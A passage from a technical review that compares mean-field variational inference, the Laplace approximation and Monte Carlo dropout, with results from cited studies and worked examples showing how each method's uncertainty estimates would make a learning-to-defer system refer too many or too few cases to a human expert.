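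The proof starts from the output, f(x) = Σ w_i ψ(a_i(x)) + b, where ψ is the ReLU function and a_i(x) is the input to hidden unit i. With the first layer fixed and the output weights independent, the variance is

Σ Var(w_i) ψ(a_i(x))² + Var(b).

Each squared term is zero on one side of a boundary and a rising parabola on the other, so it is convex. A sum of convex functions is convex, so between any two points on the line, the variance cannot exceed the larger of its values at those points. Correlated weights would add covariance terms, which can be negative and so allow the variance to be higher in between. In dropout the first layer is fixed, as this argument assumes, so the proof is complete. In the Gaussian case the first layer also varies, which adds a term that is not always convex. The proof needs the two conditions on the line to bound that term.

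Neither theorem depends on the data, the prior or the optimiser, so better training cannot remove the limit. For example, a clinic's training data might cover patients under 40 and over 70, with ages rescaled so that zero falls between the groups. If the mean-field logit variance is 0.5 in both groups, it can be at most 1 for a 55-year-old who is otherwise the same. If the reference variance at that age is 9, and the expert and the spread of mean logits are as before, the system should defer 74% of these patients but defers at most 41%.

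Foong and colleagues checked whether exact inference is equally confident in the gap, in which case the approximation would not be at fault. They used a regression problem with two clusters of points in two dimensions, and two references, HMC and a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that a Bayesian network approaches as its hidden layers get wider, and its regression posterior has an exact formula. The two references were almost indistinguishable, and both were much more uncertain between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and dropout were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

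The theorems do not cover networks with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues proved that, with two hidden layers, mean-field Gaussians can approximate any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function as closely as desired on a bounded region. The same holds for dropout if the inputs are not dropped. In the Gaussian construction, one unit in the last hidden layer outputs the desired mean and has a nearly fixed weight. A second unit outputs the desired standard deviation, and its weight has mean 0 and variance 1.

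However, training did not find such solutions. Foong and colleagues divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by that of each approximation at 300 points along the line through the two clusters. For both mean-field inference and dropout, the ratio was often around ten between the clusters and somewhat below one at the clusters. Adding layers did not help. They also started the optimiser from a solution with the right uncertainty in the gap, and maximising the ELBO removed that uncertainty. This is good evidence that the objective is partly responsible, since the family contained a better solution and the optimiser moved away from it. In shallow networks, the underlying cause is the assumption that the weights are independent. The linearised Laplace approximation, covered in the next section, can represent the uncertainty in the gap because it keeps correlations between weights.

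Foong and colleagues tested active learning, which resembles deferral because it also passes the most uncertain cases to a person, who labels them for further training. They used 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion plant, with 14 features each. They trained on five random records, then repeatedly added the one with the highest predictive variance until they had added 50. The table gives the error on test data, averaged over 20 runs. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1.

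| Inference method and choice of records | 1 hidden layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Mean-field, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
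| Dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

In active learning, choosing records by variance cut the Gaussian process's error by about two-thirds. For mean-field inference, it did six times worse than random choice with one hidden layer and made almost no difference with four. The mean-field network with one hidden layer chose no records from the clusters nearest the origin, which lie between the others, and too many from the outer clusters. A system that deferred by this variance would likewise send the outlying cases to the expert and keep the ones in the gaps. The sizes of these errors do not carry over to deferral, because in active learning each bad choice also harms the next model.

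### Does depth make independence harmless?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend mean-field inference for deep networks. They argue that only the distribution over predictions matters, and that simple distributions over a deep network's weights can produce complicated distributions over its predictions. In a network without nonlinear units such as ReLUs, the layers multiply into a single matrix. They prove that with three or more layers of independent weights, any two entries of this matrix can be correlated, and they extend part of this result to some nonlinear networks. They also prove that a mean-field network with two hidden layers and enough units can match the posterior predictive of any regression problem as closely as desired, provided the posterior predictive has a density that is continuous and positive everywhere.

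Like Foong and colleagues' result for two layers, this shows that good approximations exist, but not that training finds them. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the distributions in their proof may have a very low ELBO. They therefore examined the posterior itself, drawing HMC samples on a simple two-label problem for networks with one to ten hidden layers and about 1,000 weights each. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with full covariance and one with independent weights. The loss from assuming independence was large in shallow networks and fell rapidly with depth.

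There are two reasons for caution about this finding. The HMC runs all started from a mean-field solution, and the analysis kept only the dominant peak, so it may have examined a part of the posterior where independence happens to hold. The samples were also poor in the deeper ReLU networks, with test accuracy falling from 99% with one hidden layer to 75% with ten.

Farquhar and colleagues take their evidence on large networks from published results on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. Mean-field methods were about as accurate as methods that model correlations, but their calibration was sometimes worse. One of the methods tested, SWAG, fits a Gaussian to weights visited during training. With independent weights, its calibration error was 0.046 on one network and 0.057 on another, compared with 0.020 and 0.028 when it modeled correlations. Farquhar and colleagues treat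 these gaps as marginal, but twice the error could matter for a system with a fixed threshold. None of the comparisons measures how well the methods rank cases.

Their objections to Foong and colleagues' theorems are stronger. The theorems bound the variance of logits, which does not directly bound how often sampled networks disagree about the label. The bound also weakens quickly as features are added, because covering a whole region rather than just a line means adding up the variances at all the corners of a box, and with ten features there are 1,024 corners. The experiments were also small, with at most 55 training points in the active-learning test. Deferral systems for medical images, including the variational networks for glaucoma screening discussed later, have far more inputs and data.

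The two groups agree about shallow networks, and their results on small deep networks are fairly similar. In Farquhar and colleagues' one-dimensional example, a network with three hidden layers became more uncertain in the gap, though less so than HMC. This happened only after they had tuned the balance between prior and data. The question remains open for large classifiers, because nobody has a reference posterior for them as reliable as the Gaussian process in the small regression problems.

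### Wide networks that ignore the data

Farquhar and colleagues' proof needs very wide layers, but width can make mean-field inference ignore the data. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved that as the layers get wider, the predictions of the distribution that maximises the ELBO converge to those of the prior, for any fixed dataset and any depth. The result is about this optimal distribution, whether or not an optimiser finds it. The theorem assumes a fully connected network, independent standard Gaussian priors with suitable scaling, Gaussian noise of constant size, and an activation function that is smooth enough (Lipschitz) and odd, meaning that ψ(−a) = −ψ(a). This includes tanh but not ReLU. Under exact inference, the same wide network would learn from the data.

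The reason lies in the penalty term of the ELBO. For one hidden layer with M units and D input features, the mean prediction at x differs from the prior mean by at most

⅔ · √((1 + ‖x‖²/D)/M) · KL(q ‖ prior).

The best q must score at least as well as the prior, so its penalty cannot exceed its gain from fitting the data. That gain has a limit that does not depend on M. As M grows, the square root shrinks and the bound goes to zero.

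A two-label classifier that reverted to its prior in this way would have a mean logit of zero and a probability of 0.5 for every patient, so it would defer everyone to any expert who does better than chance. Deferring everyone is the opposite of the failure in the gap, where the system keeps cases that it should defer. If the network had a trainable constant added to its output, it could learn how common the disease is, but every patient would then get roughly the same probability, and the system would defer all of them or none.

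It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Coker and colleagues say their bounds are too loose for networks of ordinary width. With one hidden layer, the guarantee holds only if the width is much larger than the square of the number of observations, so 1,000 observations would require far more than a million units. In their experiments, the effect appeared at much smaller widths. With two training points at −1 and +1, the mean prediction was within about 0.01 of the prior mean once the layer had more than 1,000 units. They also constructed a dataset on which the predictions of ReLU networks do not revert to the prior, but wider ReLU networks still tended to fit the paper's test datasets less well.

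Practitioners often reduce the weight of the penalty term, and Coker and colleagues suggest that this may work because it counteracts the reversion. Reducing the weight also narrows the fitted posterior, so the posterior width used by the deferral rule depends partly on the weight the user chooses.

### Variational training at large scale

Recent optimisers have made mean-field inference work on much larger networks. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, introduced IVON, which costs about as much to run as AdamW, a standard optimiser. At each step it draws weights from the current Gaussian, computes the gradient there, and updates both the means and a running estimate h of the loss's curvature for each weight. It then sets each variance to

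s = 1/(λ(h + δ)),

where δ is a small constant that stands in for the prior and λ is normally the number of training examples. This is the rule from the two-weight example again, since λ(h + δ) estimates a diagonal entry of the precision matrix. IVON therefore ignores correlations just as older mean-field methods do.

A GPT-2 language model with 773 million weights predicted text slightly better when trained with IVON than with AdamW. The table gives results for image classifiers, where SGD is the other standard optimiser. CE is the calibration error, and "averaged" means that the predictions of 64 networks sampled from the posterior were averaged.

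| Training method | ResNet-50, ImageNet: accuracy | CE | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100: accuracy | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 0.066 | 64.1% | 0.278 |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.038 | 74.5% | 0.113 |
| IVON, mean weights only | 77.3% | 0.035 | 74.5% | 0.152 |
| IVON, averaged | 77.5% | 0.022 | 75.1% | 0.021 |

These networks clearly did not ignore their data. On CIFAR-100, the mean weights alone were less well calibrated than the SGD network, and averaging over the posterior removed most of the calibration error, so the posterior's spread was useful. But the results don't show whether the spread was the right size, because they include no comparison with a reference posterior.

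Users can also set the spread through λ. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses it to control how widely a language model explores during reinforcement learning. The optimiser can still fail on small problems. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that IVON diverged in 14 of 20 runs with a network of 83 weights, even after an exhaustive search for good settings.

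Chen (2026), in *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference*, tested how well IVON selects cases to keep. He fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings, and used the highest probability it gave to any answer as the confidence score. The results below are averages over ten runs and three question sets, with each set weighted by its number of questions. The last column is the largest share of questions the model could answer while keeping its error rate below 5%.

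| Training method | Accuracy | CE | Coverage at 5% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 80.5% | 0.157 | 41.8% |
| IVON, mean weights only | 81.0% | 0.112 | 56.2% |
| IVON, average of 8 samples | 81.0% | 0.095 | 58.4% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so most of the extra coverage must come from a better ranking. But the mean weights alone gave 14.4 of the 16.6 points, without using the posterior's spread at prediction time, so most of the gain seems to come from training with noisy weights. Chen also set λ to 10 million for about 8,000 training questions, which for the same curvature makes each variance about 1,200 times smaller than the usual setting would. With four samples or fewer, coverage could fall below that of the mean weights.

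## The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the weights of a trained network. In its full form, it keeps the correlations between weights that mean-field inference ignores. It can still cause too much or too little deferral, depending on the shape of the true posterior and how the system computes predictions from the Gaussian.

### From a trained network to a Gaussian

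Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, leads to a peak of the posterior, or mode. Call the weights there w*. The slope at a peak is zero, so a second-order expansion of the log posterior around w* has no linear term:

ln p(w | D) ≈ ln p(w* | D) − ½ (w − w*)ᵀ Λ (w − w*).

Here Λ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the negative log posterior at w*. It measures how sharply the posterior falls away in each direction. Taking the exponential of both sides gives a Gaussian with mean w* and covariance Λ⁻¹. If the prior gives every weight a variance of s², then

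Λ = H + I/s²,

where H is the Hessian of the training loss without the weight-decay term and I is the identity matrix.

If training stops short of a true minimum, Λ can have negative curvature in some directions, and its inverse is then not a valid covariance. Most implementations therefore replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix, Σ cₙ gₙ gₙᵀ, where gₙ is the gradient of the network's output on training case n with respect to the weights, and cₙ is a positive number, such as p(1 − p) for a two-label classifier. This matrix never has negative curvature and needs only first derivatives.

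The matrix is also very large. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, and the cost of inverting it grows with the cube of the number of weights. Practitioners use three cheaper versions:

- The diagonal version keeps only the diagonal of Λ.
- The Kronecker-factored version treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's block from two much smaller matrices, which preserves some of the correlations within a layer.
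- The last-layer version gives a distribution only to the last layer's weights and fixes the rest.

Diagonal Laplace has the same error as mean-field inference. For the two correlated weights in the previous section, full Laplace recovers the exact covariance, but diagonal Laplace gives each weight a variance of 0.19 instead of 1. A fixed threshold therefore again defers too few cases overall.

Raising the prior variance s² widens the posterior most in directions where the data contribute little curvature. If the data contribute curvature h in a direction, the posterior variance there is 1/(h + 1/s²). When h is 100, raising s² from 1 to 10 leaves the variance at about 0.01. When h is 0.01, the same change raises it from 0.99 to 9.1. Predictions for familiar inputs depend mostly on directions that the data have constrained, so a wider prior mainly adds uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs.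 The change can therefore alter how cases rank by uncertainty as well as the deferral rate.

### When the posterior is skewed

Laplace centres its Gaussian on the mode, which may be far from the mean if the posterior has a long tail on one side. Gaussian process classification is a useful test of this because the posterior has a single peak and long HMC runs provide a good reference. The model gives each case a latent value f, used in place of the logit, and sets the probability of "yes" to Φ(f). The latent values have a Gaussian prior, with correlations between similar cases.

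*Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Kuss and Rasmussen, 2005) illustrates the problem with one latent value, a prior variance of 25 and a single "yes" label. The label rules out most negative values but hardly affects large positive ones. The posterior therefore peaks close to zero, while most of its probability lies at larger values. The table shows results for this example and for two other prior variances. The last two columns give the probability of "yes" for a second case with the same features.

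| Prior variance | Exact mean | Laplace mean | Exact variance | Laplace variance | Exact probability | Laplace probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.667 | 0.653 |
| 25 | 3.91 | 1.85 | 9.70 | 5.47 | 0.911 | 0.767 |
| 10,000 | 79.8 | 3.73 | 3,634 | 669 | 0.995 | 0.557 |

With a prior variance of 25 and an expert who is right 80% of the time, the system should keep the second case, but the Laplace approximation causes it to defer. The Laplace posterior's variance is too small, which would normally make the model overconfident, but its mean is also too close to zero, and this has the larger effect. Correcting only the variance would increase the error by lowering the probability from 0.767 to 0.71.

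Kuss and Rasmussen argue that the gap between mode and mean widens as the number of cases grows. Most of the probability of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell far from its centre. Conditioning on the labels removes the parts of the shell that are inconsistent with them, which moves the mean a long way but leaves the mode near the origin.

They checked this on 767 training images of handwritten threes and fives. HMC agreed closely with expectation propagation (EP), a method that fits a Gaussian by matching the mean and variance of each latent value. Laplace's probabilities were too close to 0.5. For one image, the probability of a five was below 0.1% under EP and about 18% under Laplace. An expert who is right 95% of the time would receive this image under Laplace but not under EP.

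The comparison below covers five of the six datasets. Information is the average number of bits a prediction adds about the true label, beyond what the label frequencies provide. Higher is better, and the maximum is about 1.

| Dataset | Error rate: Laplace | Error rate: EP | Information: Laplace | Information: EP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of crabs | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.682 | 0.908 |
| Threes and fives | 2.3% | 2.2% | 0.849 | 0.902 |
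| Sonar echoes | 15.4% | 13.9% | 0.439 | 0.537 |
| Breast cancer | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.804 | 0.805 |
| Diabetes | 22.8% | 22.6% | 0.252 | 0.253 |

On the crabs dataset, the Laplace approximation loses a quarter of the information but makes no more mistakes. It loses almost nothing on the two medical datasets. The prior settings were chosen separately for each method, which may explain part of the difference on the other datasets.

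*Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification* (Nickisch and Rasmussen, 2008) extended the comparison to seven methods and 96 combinations of dataset, prior and link function. It confirmed that Laplace's variance is too small and its predictions are underconfident when the posterior is far from Gaussian. When the posterior is nearly Gaussian, which happens when the labels are noisy, all the Gaussian methods tested did well.

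At one setting, the Laplace approximation misclassified only 16 of 773 test digits but scored just 0.25 bits. A model that was right 98% of the time would get this score if it gave every digit a confidence of about 0.6. With a deferral threshold of 0.8, it would send every digit to the expert. If the expert were right 80% of the time, mistakes would rise from 2 to 20 per 100 digits. This increase is much larger than in the earlier examples because the model is much more accurate than the expert on the deferred digits.

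Resetting the threshold may repair much of this damage, because the shrinkage may change the order of the cases very little. Kuss and Rasmussen plotted the Laplace means against the EP means and found a roughly linear relation, but neither study measured the ranking directly.

More data removes the skew only if the number of parameters stays fixed. Under standard conditions, the posterior then approaches a Gaussian, and the Laplace approximation recovers its covariance. This guarantee does not apply to Gaussian process classification, because every new training case adds a latent value. It is also of little use for networks with more weights than training cases.

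Variational Laplace, which is common in neuroscience, can miss the right variance even in this limit. It divides the parameters into blocks and gives each block its own Gaussian, whose covariance is the inverse of the block's part of Λ. If the two correlated weights are in different blocks, each gets a variance of 0.19 again, however much data there is. This makes the posterior too narrow and usually leads to too little deferral. The error disappears if the blocks are uncorrelated. With a single block, variational Laplace is the ordinary Laplace approximation. Keck shows that variational Laplace has the same limit as the exact posterior for a linear model with the coefficients and the noise level in separate blocks.

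### Sampling weights or linearising the network

A system can predict from the Laplace posterior by drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with each draw. It can also replace the network with its linear approximation around w*,

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w*) + g(x)ᵀ (w − w*),

where g(x) is the gradient of the output at x. The output is then Gaussian with mean f(x, w*) and variance g(x)ᵀ Λ⁻¹ g(x), and no sampling is necessary.

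A network with two weights shows how much the choice matters. Suppose its logit for a certain type of patient is the product w₁w₂, and the training data include a very large number of such patients, 95% of whom had the disease. The product must then be close to 3, since σ(3) is 0.95. The pairs of weights that satisfy this lie along a curve, and the mode is at w₁ = w₂ = √3. In the Gauss-Newton matrix, the data contribute no curvature in the direction that raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount, so the variance in that direction equals the prior variance, say 4.

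The Gaussian extends along a straight line, but the weights that fit the data lie along a curve. A draw at distance t along the line has a logit of 3 − t²/2, so over the draws the logit averages 1 instead of 3, and the probability averages 0.72. Linearising gives almost exactly 0.95, because the gradient is zero in the flat direction. If the expert is 80% accurate, the system defers these patients when it uses sampling but correctly keeps them when it uses linearisation.

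The posterior in this example has a second mode at w₁ = w₂ = −√3, which Laplace ignores. This does no harm because the two modes give the same product. But missing a mode that represents a different function can lead to too little deferral, as in the melanoma example with three networks.

*Self-Supervised Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (Rodemann, Marquard and colleagues, 2026) avoids the weight posterior. The method adds the model's own prediction for a new case to the training data, refits the model, and computes the predictive density from the resulting changes in the log likelihood, the log prior and the curvature. A second version skips the refit to save computation. Both versions were better calibrated than classical Laplace in regression tasks. Calibration can improve when a spread that is too wide narrows or when one that is too narrow widens, so this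 result does not show whether the method would raise or lower a deferral rate.

### Cases between clusters of data

*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li and colleagues, 2019) trained networks with 50 hidden units on noisy points from two separate stretches of a sine wave. Linearised Laplace and HMC were both confident at the data and uncertain in the gap between the two stretches. Mean-field inference was about equally confident everywhere. Sampling weights from the Laplace posterior instead gave error bars wide enough to fill the whole plot. A system that defers when the variance exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore defer mainly in the gap with linearised Laplace, defer too few cases there with mean-field inference, and defer nearly everything with sampled Laplace.

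The reason is that uncertainty in the gap requires weights to compensate for one another. A ReLU network fits a line with kinks, and the data don't determine where a kink between the clusters lies. If a change in one weight moves the kink, other weights must also change to keep the line passing through the data. Full Laplace can represent these joint changes because it keeps the correlations between weights.

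Foong and colleagues then tested the methods on nine standard regression datasets. Besides the usual random test sets, they made gap test sets by sorting the records by one feature and holding out the middle third. The table gives the average log probability density that networks with one hidden layer of tanh units assigned to the correct answers on two datasets. Higher values are better.

| Method | Building energy: random | Building energy: gap | Ship propulsion: random | Ship propulsion: gap |
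|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network alone | −1.1 | −104.5 | 5.5 | −260.3 |
| Mean-field inference | −0.8 | −100.2 | 5.8 | −385.3 |
| Laplace, sampled | −2.8 | −14.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Laplace, linearised | −0.8 | −6.5 | 6.4 | −15.7 |

Foong and colleagues conclude that only linearised Laplace does well on the random test sets without failing catastrophically in the gaps. This looks generous given the ship data, where linearised Laplace scores 22 points lower in the gap than on the random test set. If its stated spread was about right on the random set, its typical error in the gap was more than six stated standard deviations, even if the spread had grown tenfold there. A system with a fixed threshold on the variance could still keep many records that it should defer. Sampled Laplace avoids this failure because its spread is wide, but it scores worse on both random test sets. It also loses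 its advantage in the ship gap with two hidden layers, where it scores −52.0 against −20.8 for the linearised version.

ReLU units cause a further problem for linearisation because the gradient jumps where a unit switches on or off, and the variance jumps with it. Two nearly identical patients on either side of such a point could get different decisions. To avoid these jumps, Foong and colleagues used tanh units with the Laplace approximation.

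The last-layer version is less reliable in gaps in the data. In regression with Gaussian noise of known size, it amounts to Bayesian linear regression on the network's learned features. Lorsung (2021), in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*, found that such models, when trained in the ordinary way, can drastically underestimate uncertainty where data are scarce, and that their uncertainty in a gap was inconsistent. The features are fixed, so the posterior covers only different ways of combining them. If all the combinations that fit the data also agree in the gap, the variance there stays low and the system defers too little. In the sine-wave experiment, however, Foong and colleagues found higher uncertainty in the gap with a last-layer posterior, so the failure depends on which features the network learns. Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch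 its inputs, is one attempt to control this.

### Cases far from the data

The confidence of a ReLU network without a posterior approaches 1 as inputs move far from the training data. The network is linear beyond its last kink in a given direction, so multiplying the input by a large number δ multiplies the logit by nearly the same number.

Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a Gaussian over the weights prevents this in networks with two labels. Under the linearised approximation, the standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to δ. If the mean grows as mδ and the standard deviation as rδ, the confidence is

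σ( |m|δ / √(1 + πr²δ²/8) ),

which approaches σ(1.6 |m|/r) instead of 1. A Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough for such a limit to exist.

A limit below 1 does not guarantee deferral, however. With m = 2 and r = 1, the confidence is 0.85 at δ = 1 and rises towards 0.96 further out, so a system with a threshold of 0.8 keeps the case at all these distances. With that threshold, the system defers the most distant cases only if |m| is less than about 0.87r. The upper bound in the last-layer theorem is often weak because it depends on the smallest variance in any direction, which can be tiny after training on a large dataset. If that variance is 0.01 and the mean weight vector has length 2, the bound differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹³ or less.

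Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with ten labels. The table shows their average confidence on familiar images, on photographs of house numbers, and on random noise multiplied by 2,000. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Training data and test images | Network alone | Last-layer Laplace | Diagonal Laplace | Kronecker-factored Laplace |
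|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: familiar digits | 99.2% | 98.4% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| MNIST: scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 84.9% | 55.6% |
| CIFAR-10: familiar photographs | 97.1% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10: house numbers | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.3% | 43.0% |
| CIFAR-10: scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 60.7% | 61.8% |

With a threshold of 0.8, all the Laplace versions would defer most of the noise to a person on CIFAR-10, but last-layer Laplace would defer almost none of it on MNIST. The successes are also partly due to tuning, because Kristiadi and colleagues chose the prior variance to give high confidence on familiar images and low confidence on random noise, then tested on scaled-up random noise. The house numbers are a fairer test because they were not used in the tuning.

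This tuning lowers confidence on familiar images too. In a two-label version of CIFAR-10, last-layer Laplace reduced average confidence from 96.3% to 76.4%, although the model's answers did not change. A system that defers when confidence is below 0.8 would then defer on a familiar photograph with average confidence, so it would probably defer too often. Choosing the prior variance that best fits held-out familiar data would avoid this, but as Kristiadi and colleagues point out, such data can't be used to check confidence far from the training data.

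A system that sets its threshold to meet a target deferral rate would gain much less from the lower confidence on house numbers. The chance that a familiar CIFAR-10 photograph gets higher confidence than a house number is 95.8% for the network alone, 96.4% with last-layer Laplace and 94.8% with the Kronecker-factored version. With last-layer Laplace, the chance that an MNIST digit gets higher confidence than scaled noise is only 9.6%, so any threshold low enough to keep most of the digits would also keep most of the noise.

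## Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout is the easiest of the four methods to add to an existing network, because it needs neither a fitted Gaussian nor a Hessian. But its spread depends mainly on the dropout rate, which the user chooses, and hardly at all on the amount of training data. The number of cases a system defers therefore depends partly on that choice.

### Repeated passes with dropout left on

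Dropout began as a way to keep networks from fitting the noise in their training data. At each training step, it sets each unit to zero with probability p, the dropout rate. It is normally switched off for prediction. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed leaving it on and running the network many times on the same case. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their variance measures the model's uncertainty. In regression, the variance of the noise is added to the variance of the outputs.

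The passes can run in parallel, and a network already trained with dropout needs no retraining. Gal and Ghahramani suggested handing uncertain inputs to a person, for example in a post office that sorts letters by zip code. When they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and extrapolated far beyond them, ordinary prediction gave a confident but wrong value. Repeated passes also gave a wrong value, but with a wide spread.

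Gal and Ghahramani justify the procedure as variational inference with an unusual q. Under q, each weight matrix is M · diag(z), where M holds the learned weights and each entry of z is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Estimating the first term of the ELBO with one random z per training case gives the usual dropout training loss with its sign reversed. The KL penalty is approximately weight decay. Ordinary dropout training therefore roughly maximises the ELBO, and each pass at prediction time uses weights drawn from q. The distribution q approximates the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, which stacks Gaussian processes in layers.

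This training adjusts M but leaves p at the value the user set.

### The variance in a linear model

The effect of p is easiest to see in a linear model with logit Σ w_j x_j and dropout on the inputs. Software usually divides the surviving inputs by 1 − p to keep the average logit unchanged. Each product w_j x_j then becomes 0 with probability p and w_j x_j/(1 − p) otherwise, which gives it a variance of (w_j x_j)² · p/(1 − p). The inputs drop out independently, so the variances add up:

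v = p/(1 − p) · Σ (w_j x_j)².

*Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (Wager, Wang and Liang, 2013) uses this variance to explain how dropout affects training. For a two-label model, dropout adds a penalty of roughly ½ v q(1 − q) for each training case, where q is the predicted probability.

The formula does not depend on how well the data determine the weights. Suppose two patients both have a mean logit of 2, and p is 0.5. For the first patient, a single feature supplies the whole logit, so v is 4. For the second, 20 features supply 0.1 each, so v is 0.2. The first patient's logit is 0 or 4 with equal chance, so the average probability is 0.74. The second patient's is about 0.87. If the expert is right 80% of the time, the system defers the first patient and keeps the second, even if the data determine the weight on the first patient's feature very precisely.

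The opposite error occurs with a feature that was zero for every training patient. Weight decay pulls its weight to zero, so the feature adds nothing to v at any dropout rate. Under the exact posterior, the weight keeps its prior variance, say 1, so a new patient with a value of 3 for this feature has a logit variance of at least 9. With a mean logit of 2, the probability is at most 0.72, and the system should defer.

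### Why more data does not narrow the spread

In linear regression, the exact posterior covariance of the weights is

(XᵀX/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹,

where X holds the training inputs, σ² is the noise variance and s² the prior variance. XᵀX grows in proportion to the number of training cases n, so the variance falls roughly as 1/n. At fixed weights, the dropout variance does not change.

In a rough classification example, a patient has 16 features, each +1 or −1, the weights have size 0.5, and the mean logit is 2. The squared products of the weights and features sum to 4, so v is 1 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 4 at a rate of 0.5. If the features are uncorrelated, the prior variances are 1, and each training case adds 0.15 to the precision of every weight, the logit variance under the exact posterior is about 16/(1 + 0.15n) after n training cases. The table holds the mean logit fixed.

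| Training cases | Exact variance | Exact probability | Dropout at 0.2 | Dropout at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 0.744 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 0.777 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.876 | 0.845 | 0.777 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.777 |

With a threshold of 0.8, a system using the exact posterior defers this patient until it has about 32 training cases, and keeps the patient after that. With a dropout rate of 0.2 the system always keeps the patient, and with a rate of 0.5 it always defers. At a rate of 0.2, the variance is about six times too small with 10 cases, correct with 100 and about nine times too large with 1,000.

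Retraining on the larger dataset changes the weights but does not remove the spread. *Machine Learning's Dropout Training is Distributionally Robust Optimal* (2020) shows that, for linear regression with uncorrelated, mean-zero features, the learned weights approach 1 − p times the best weights as the dataset grows. Substituting this limit into the formula shows that v approaches p(1 − p) times the sum of squared products for the best weights, which is not zero.

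*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves a related result for any network architecture. Duplicating every training case leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, because training minimises an average loss, which duplication does not change. Under Bayes' rule, the extra observations would narrow the posterior. Osband and colleagues call their lemma "somewhat contrived", since new data are not copies of old data, but the linear limit shows that the problem persists with new data. In Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, weight decay weakens as the dataset grows, but this tends to enlarge the weights and so widen the spread.

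### Osband's objection in numbers

Osband first raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended his calculation. Their simplest network has K weights and no inputs, and its output is the sum of the weights that survive dropout. If it learns to predict a set of numbers with average ȳ, the variance of its output after training is

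K p(1 − p) ȳ² / (K(1 − p) + p)².

The formula includes neither the count of the numbers nor their spread. Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula with 500 weights and 3,200 numbers averaging 10. The last column below gives the exact posterior variance of the average, assuming a flat prior and known noise.

| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of the data | Formula | Measured variance | Exact posterior variance |
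|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.0003 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.050 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.199 | 0.249 | 0.031 |

Dropout overstates the uncertainty in every row, by a factor of 2 to 700. It would understate the uncertainty with less data. For example, with 200 numbers and a standard deviation of 10, the exact variance would be 0.5, ten times the formula's value at a dropout rate of 0.2.

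The variance also grows with the square of the network's prediction. Verdoja and Kyrki found similar behaviour in small nonlinear networks trained on 32,000 samples, where the spread varied with the size of the output and the dropout rate. However, when the target was a constant plus noise, a network with a bias term in its last layer set all its weights to zero and stored the constant in the bias. Its spread was zero, so a system that deferred cases with high variance would have deferred none.

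### Comparison with exact posteriors

Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, argue that the method is essentially non-Bayesian. With P weights that can each drop out, the approximate posterior q has at most 2^P separate points, because every weight is either zero or its learned value. They fitted a regression with ten weights, whose exact posterior is a Gaussian with a single peak. Dropout allowed 1,024 functions, and the true function was not among them. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout distribution was infinite, compared with 3.2 for mean-field inference and 0.8 for a Gaussian that models correlations. The dropout distribution has many peaks because weights are switched on or off, not because of anything in the data.

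The infinite divergence matters little for deferral. Any finite set of points diverges infinitely from the posterior, even a thousand draws from the exact posterior, which would give excellent predictions. Le Folgoc and colleagues also offer a more useful interpretation, in which dropout changes the model by giving each weight an on-off switch. The spread does not contract because the method samples these switches from their prior instead of updating them with the data.

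### Learning the dropout rate

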